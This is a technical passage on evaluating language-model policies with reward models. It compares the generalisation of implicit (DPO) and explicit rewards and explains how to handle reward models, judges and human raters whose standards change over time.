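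Because an explicit reward model is stored separately, it stays the same while developers continue to train the policy, but an implicit reward changes with every update unless they keep the old copy of the policy. If each checkpoint scores itself, a checkpoint 1 nat from the reference gets β and a later one at 4 nats gets 4β, even if quality fell in between. Implicit rewards also require token probabilities from both the policy and the reference model.

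### How well implicit rewards generalise

Implicit rewards have usually been less accurate than explicit ones on unfamiliar text. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each ranked a preferred response above a rejected one. On familiar data they were about equally accurate. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 percent of the comparisons between the two, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The gap also appeared when the prompts stayed the same and a different language model wrote the responses, which is the situation in off-policy evaluation.

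Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute much of the difference between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit model's sensitivity to exact wording. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Sure" less likely, even if both begin the same answer.

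Explicit and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four hand-written agreeing responses and four disagreeing ones. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, far below chance. An evaluator using the implicit models would therefore have reversed nearly every ranking of the paraphrases.

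The next table shows accuracy in more realistic conditions, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. "Reworded" means paraphrased or translated responses for the models trained on chat, and a different set of mathematics problems for those trained on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
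| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards were clearly better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, so they are not worse under every kind of change. Razin and colleagues do not establish why, but they rule out one popular explanation for the general weakness, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. When the task was to find a route through a graph, implicit models recognised 99.3 percent of correct answers but could not produce any.

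Results on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), are consistent with the gap but don't establish its cause. A DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4 percent, while a leading explicit reward model of the same size averaged 70.0 percent and an older one with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.9 percent. The models were also trained on different data, which may account for much of the difference.

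Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in an evaluator of new policies. If two models give the same answers in different words, the implicit reward may score them differently, as importance weights would. However, these tests all measure how well a reward model ranks pairs, not how far off its average score is. An average of implicit rewards would also need calibration, which is as difficult as for other scores learned from comparisons because the term β log Z(x) is missing.

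### Objectives that change over time

Even an explicit objective can change between evaluations. Suppose a developer retrains a Bradley–Terry reward model after each release. Last year's version gave last year's model an average of 1.2, and this year's version gives the new model 1.5. Each version has its own zero point, so comparing the two averages doesn't show which model is better. The developer can fix this by scoring the old model's stored responses with the new reward model. This takes little compute, but it requires keeping the responses as well as their scores.

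Freezing one reward model makes scores comparable, but not necessarily correct. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a frozen reward model, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes on stories, as the standard for other models. The paper warns that agreement with those votes does not show that the model's preferences are reliable for responses from later policies.

A prompted judge can change without notice if its provider updates the model behind the same name. Re-scoring a fixed set of responses before each evaluation will show whether the scores have changed. The ground-truth labels still define the value, so a new judge needs only a new calibration map. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the residual test with fresh labels for each period, as well as for each policy.

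Changes in the raters are harder to repair because they alter the labels. Suppose raters gave the old model an average of 0.70 in January and the new one 0.74 in June. To check whether the raters' standards had moved, the developer had the June raters rescore 100 of the old model's January responses. Those responses averaged 0.70 in January and 0.76 in June, so the raters had become more lenient. By the June standard, the new model scored 0.02 below the old one, not 0.04 above it.

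If the differences between the paired ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated shift of 0.06 has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.05. There is no longer evidence that the new model is better, but 100 overlapping labels are too few to show that it is worse. The calculation is prediction-powered inference with the January ratings as the predictions. It works for the old model because the re-rated responses came from that model. Raters may have relaxed their standards for some styles more than others, so the shift may differ for another model.

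Pooling labels from both periods without overlap can create a false preference. If the old model wrote short answers for strict raters and the new one wrote long answers for lenient raters, a reward model fitted to all the labels will learn that long answers are better. No later adjustment can separate the effect of length from that of leniency, because the two always occur together in these data.

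Sometimes the policy changes what people want. Suppose people accustomed to the old model rate its answers 0.70 and the new model's 0.65. After a month with the new model, they rate the old answers 0.66 and the new ones 0.72. People here prefer whichever model they are used to. We can't infer the later ratings from the old logs, because nobody in them had used the new model. Scoring the stored responses again would help only if the raters had used the new model.

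A developer could measure a model's effect on users' preferences by randomly assigning users to one of the two models for a month, then asking both groups to rate the same responses. Each model would then have two values, one from each group's ratings. To choose between them, the developer would have to decide whether the objective is what users prefer before the change or what they come to prefer after it.
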